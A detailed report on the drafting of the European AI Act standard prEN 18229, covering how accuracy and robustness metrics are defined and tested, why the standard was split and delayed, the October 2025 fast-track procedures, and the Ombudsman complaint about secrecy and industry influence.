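If a disease affects 100 people in a population of 10,000, a screening system that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate. It would meet a 95% accuracy threshold even though it detects none of the cases. In other sectors, even counting the errors is difficult. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, and experts may disagree about who was the best candidate for a job.

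A standard for all sectors can regulate how providers choose, justify, measure and declare their metrics. For example, the provider of a disease-screening system might choose the share of ill people the system finds and the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. The provider would justify these metrics by explaining that a missed case does more harm than an extra test. It would then measure both on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data, and declare the results in the instructions for use.

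Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a disease, and a system finds 94% of the ill people and wrongly flags 6% of the healthy ones. It would flag 94 people who are ill and 594 who are not, so only about one in seven of those flagged would have the disease. A doctor needs to know this proportion to interpret a positive result, and it depends on how common the disease is as well as on the system. A useful requirement would therefore make providers declare the conditions of an accuracy test along with its result.

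Shared terminology would also help. In medicine, a test's "sensitivity" is the share of ill people it detects. AESIA's guide to robustness (2025) uses the same word for how far a system's output may vary when its input changes. Part 4 of the CEN-CENELEC standard could settle such differences, since its published scope includes terminology.

### Robustness: stable in what way, and against what?

Robustness depends even more on context. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) says a provider must specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. A camera system may need to cope with fog, while a credit model may need to cope with a recession. The paper notes that the Commission's request calls for a range of technical options for providers to choose from, but finds that the planned standards, which aim to cover all sectors, lack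 this detail. That criticism dates from November 2025, before robustness had its own part, so Part 5 may address it.

More specialised standards could supply some of the missing detail. JTC 21 is working on evaluation methods for computer vision and natural language processing, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Because these documents are organised by technology rather than sector, they can help a provider choose a test but not decide what result is good enough for a hospital. Article 15(2) of the AI Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is intended to inform that work.

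In the meantime, AESIA advises providers to document their robustness metrics and thresholds and how to interpret them. One of its worked examples is a system that detects false reports. The main danger is that a few words could make the system classify a true report as false, so that nobody deals with it properly. To test for this, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, makes new versions by randomly changing 5% of the words, and checks whether the system's answers stay the same.

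An outsider could repeat this practical test, but its results need careful interpretation. Changing one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a report, so a different answer may be correct. AESIA also warns that such a test gives assurance only for the cases tested and others very close to them, and recommends testing as extensively as possible. If a provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness, AESIA advises that the system must be able to interrupt its own operation in a controlled way.

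## Why was the standard split up and delayed, and what was disputed?

prEN 18229 began as one document on five subjects. Working Group 4 first split it because the experts had made more progress on some subjects than on others. The work still ran late, and in autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their own procedures to speed it up, which worried some of the experts. Around the same time, a campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman about secrecy and industry influence in the drafting of AI standards.

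### One draft, 2,000 comments

By February 2025, Working Group 4 had circulated a first draft of the whole framework and received more than 2,000 comments from national standards bodies, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 7* (2025). The group drastically reduced the number of comments and met every week to deal with the rest.

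The group had to shorten the list because of the time involved. At roughly five minutes each, 2,000 comments would take about 167 hours, or more than a year and a half of weekly two-hour meetings. Even with the shorter list, the group was still working through comments in April, according to ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 8* (2025).

### What the Commission found in its early review

In February 2025, JTC 21 also sent the Commission provisional drafts of six standards, including prEN 18229. About a dozen officials reviewed them, and by April the Commission had returned preliminary assessments of five drafts, including prEN 18229. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission named three main problems: how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It did not say which drafts had which problems.

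The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources.

These criteria are hard to meet in a standard for all sectors, especially on robustness, where the right test depends on how people use the system. A standard that follows the rule about competence and resources has little room to require enough trained staff for human oversight.

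### From one document to five

When JTC 21 met in Stavanger, Norway, in May 2025, Working Group 4 was due to decide by the end of June whether to split the draft, according to ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 9* (2025). By September it had decided to split it into two parts. ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 10* (2025) attributes the split to "different levels of progress". The work on logging, transparency and human oversight was further along than the work on accuracy and robustness, although the group still wanted contributions on those first three topics, including from civil society.

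In December 2025 the committee was launching internal ballots on both parts and expected to send the first to enquiry on 23 January 2026 and the second on 11 February, according to ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 12* (2025). It missed both dates. The February issue, ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 13* (2026), still described two parts, but Part 1 covered only logging when it went to enquiry on 28 May, four months late.

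| Part | Enquiry date planned in December 2025 | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logging | 23 January 2026 | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
| 2. Transparency | 23 January 2026 | DIN lists a German draft dated January 2027 |
| 3. Human oversight | 23 January 2026 | Out for comment since August 2026 |
| 4. Accuracy | 11 February 2026 | Project started on 4 August 2026 |
| 5. Robustness | 11 February 2026 | Project started on 4 August 2026 |

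The start dates for Parts 4 and 5 are administrative, since a combined text on accuracy and robustness already existed in January.

Uneven progress probably explains the second split too, since a combined text would have been delayed until every subject was ready. Logging was ready in May and human oversight in August, but transparency was still not ready by then.

The split also has drawbacks. Each part needs its own enquiry, Annex ZA and citation in the Official Journal, and the subjects overlap. Suppose a hospital read the draft on human oversight in August and concluded that logs should record how long a reviewer spent on each case. That comment belonged in the enquiry on Part 1, but its twelve weeks ended around 20 August, so the hospital had little or no time to submit it.

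The second split also explains why older documents, such as a data sheet from Portail Qualité, use "Part 2" for accuracy and robustness.

### Why the work took so long

At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, but many people can comment on a draft without being able to write a testable requirement for it. ETUC reported that the standard on datasets still needed more contributions. Earlier that year, an outside project called EUACT-AI had offered funding to experts who would help with the drafting.

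The committee's size probably slowed the work too. In March 2025, JTC 21 issued advice on running meetings with large numbers of experts. It also issued a paper on managing stress from heavy workloads, ETUC reported.

prEN 18229 had a further problem, because it depends on the unfinished risk management standard. An internal draft of that standard drew more than 1,300 comments of its own in 2025.

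The timetable was also tight from the start. The Commission first requested the standards before legislators had agreed the AI Act, so the experts began without a final text. According to ETUC, CEN and CENELEC insisted on having enough time when they prepared their answer to the amended request in early 2025. By the end of that year, the Commission was pressing them to deliver standards that CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue".

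### The October 2025 measures

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, put most new JTC 21 projects on hold so that the experts could concentrate on the standards the Commission had requested. ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 11* (2025) describes this decision and the larger package the boards adopted on 14–16 October.

The October package had two main measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments". Second, CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without a formal vote if it passed its enquiry.

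prEN 18229 was very probably one of the six drafts, though CEN-CENELEC did not name them in its announcement. Working Group 2 had just agreed the text on quality management, so that draft needed no help. The other requested standards covered risk management, datasets, bias, cybersecurity, conformity assessment and the subjects of prEN 18229. That makes six drafts, or seven if the two parts of prEN 18229 count separately, and any six of those seven would include at least one of the two parts. This reasoning fails only if the boards also counted supporting standards, such as the one on computer vision.

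Some experts in the working groups "expressed concerns", according to ETUC, which did not set out their arguments. A comparison of the two procedures shows what the experts stood to lose.

| Step | Normal procedure | Under the October 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the draft | The working group | A small drafting group, for six drafts |
| Role of other experts | Take part throughout | Comment on a nearly finished text |
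| Comments from a successful enquiry | Can change the text before publication | Wait for the next version |
| Final decision | Formal vote on the revised text | The enquiry itself |

The third row matters most for the content of the standard. Suppose a national body finds a serious gap in the draft on logging, such as no rule for what to do when storage is full. Under the normal procedure, it could support the draft and expect the committee to discuss the gap before publication. Under the new one, it would have to either vote against the draft and risk more delay, or vote for it and accept the gap in the first published version. If the Commission cited that version, providers could rely on a standard with a known gap until a new version replaced it.

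CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they balanced speed against inclusiveness and consensus. The working groups would still see every draft, anyone could still comment during the enquiry, and JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. The committee's chair also drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

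This reply is convincing about people's ability to comment but less so about their influence, because after a successful enquiry nobody would have to deal with their comments before the standard took effect. The case for speed was also strong. Without cited standards, providers would have to work out for themselves how to meet the law, and for a small company an imperfect standard may be better than none.

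EN 18286, the quality management standard, could not use the shortcut because it failed its enquiry. Part 1 of prEN 18229 could still use the shortcut if it passes its enquiry.

The Commission supported the measures and decided to move its HAS assessments ahead of each enquiry. This lowers the risk that national bodies approve a text that the Commission then rejects, but it also means that the Commission assesses each draft before the public can point out its faults.

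### The complaint about secrecy and industry influence

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published *Bias baked in*, a report arguing that large technology companies were shaping the AI standards that would apply to them. While preparing the report, the group asked the European Commission whether a process with no minutes, no list of participants and extensive confidentiality rules allowed enough democratic control. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. Under the same code, though, participants who use what they learn in meetings may not identify other attendees or their employers without those attendees' consent, unless the official minutes already contain the information.

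In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue. The group argued that the drafting of such standards should be open too. It wanted the public to know who employs the experts and which clients the consultants represent, and to see minutes and working documents. It also asked for better representation of civil society.

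The European Commission argued in its reply of 12 February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the standards.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did not consider the matter settled. In a letter to the Commission's president on 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), she pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards. It had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

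The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Companies that sell AI systems could not make that declaration, so the committee would lose their technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it doesn't explain why participants should not have to name their employers.

On industry influence, the Commission cited a 2025 survey of JTC 21 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, where outsiders cannot check them, and "independents" might include consultants whose clients are unknown. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the text. But Corporate Europe Observatory could not easily prove its claim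 either, because the experts' affiliations are secret. The Commission told the group in August 2025 that even it had no documents listing them.

Civil society is represented in the committee. ETUC leads its task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. Even so, the Commission's evaluation found that such organisations struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

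The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

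The European Ombudsman's public announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put that request in its headline. The outcome was mixed, although the headline alone might suggest that the complaint had succeeded. The decision does not itself change CEN-CENELEC's confidentiality rules. If the Commission acts on the suggestions quickly, the parts on accuracy and robustness could benefit most because they are furthest from completion.

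### If the standards are late or deficient

In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the duties for high-risk systems only once standards and other support were available. The adopted law instead sets fixed dates, starting in December 2027, so a late standard does not delay the duties.

If the standards are not ready or not good enough, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. A system that meets them also gains a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any for the time being. It prefers standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, but it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

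The Commission suggested that it could issue guidance instead if the standards were delayed. Guidance would be quicker to produce and would help providers understand what the authorities expect, but it would not create a presumption of conformity. A technical report that JTC 21 is preparing on how the AI Act standards fit together would not create one either. The committee proposed the report partly to help companies prepare in case the standards were late, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

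After a standard is cited in the Official Journal, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it does not fully meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. This could matter for any part of prEN 18229 that skips the formal vote, because its critics would already have a list of unresolved comments from the enquiry.

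The Commission is also reviewing Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs European standard-setting. According to ETUC, the Commission published an evaluation of the law in June 2025 and began preparing a revision. The committee will probably still have to finish prEN 18229 under the existing law, because any new regulation needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, and the Commission's request for the standard expires on 28 February 2027.
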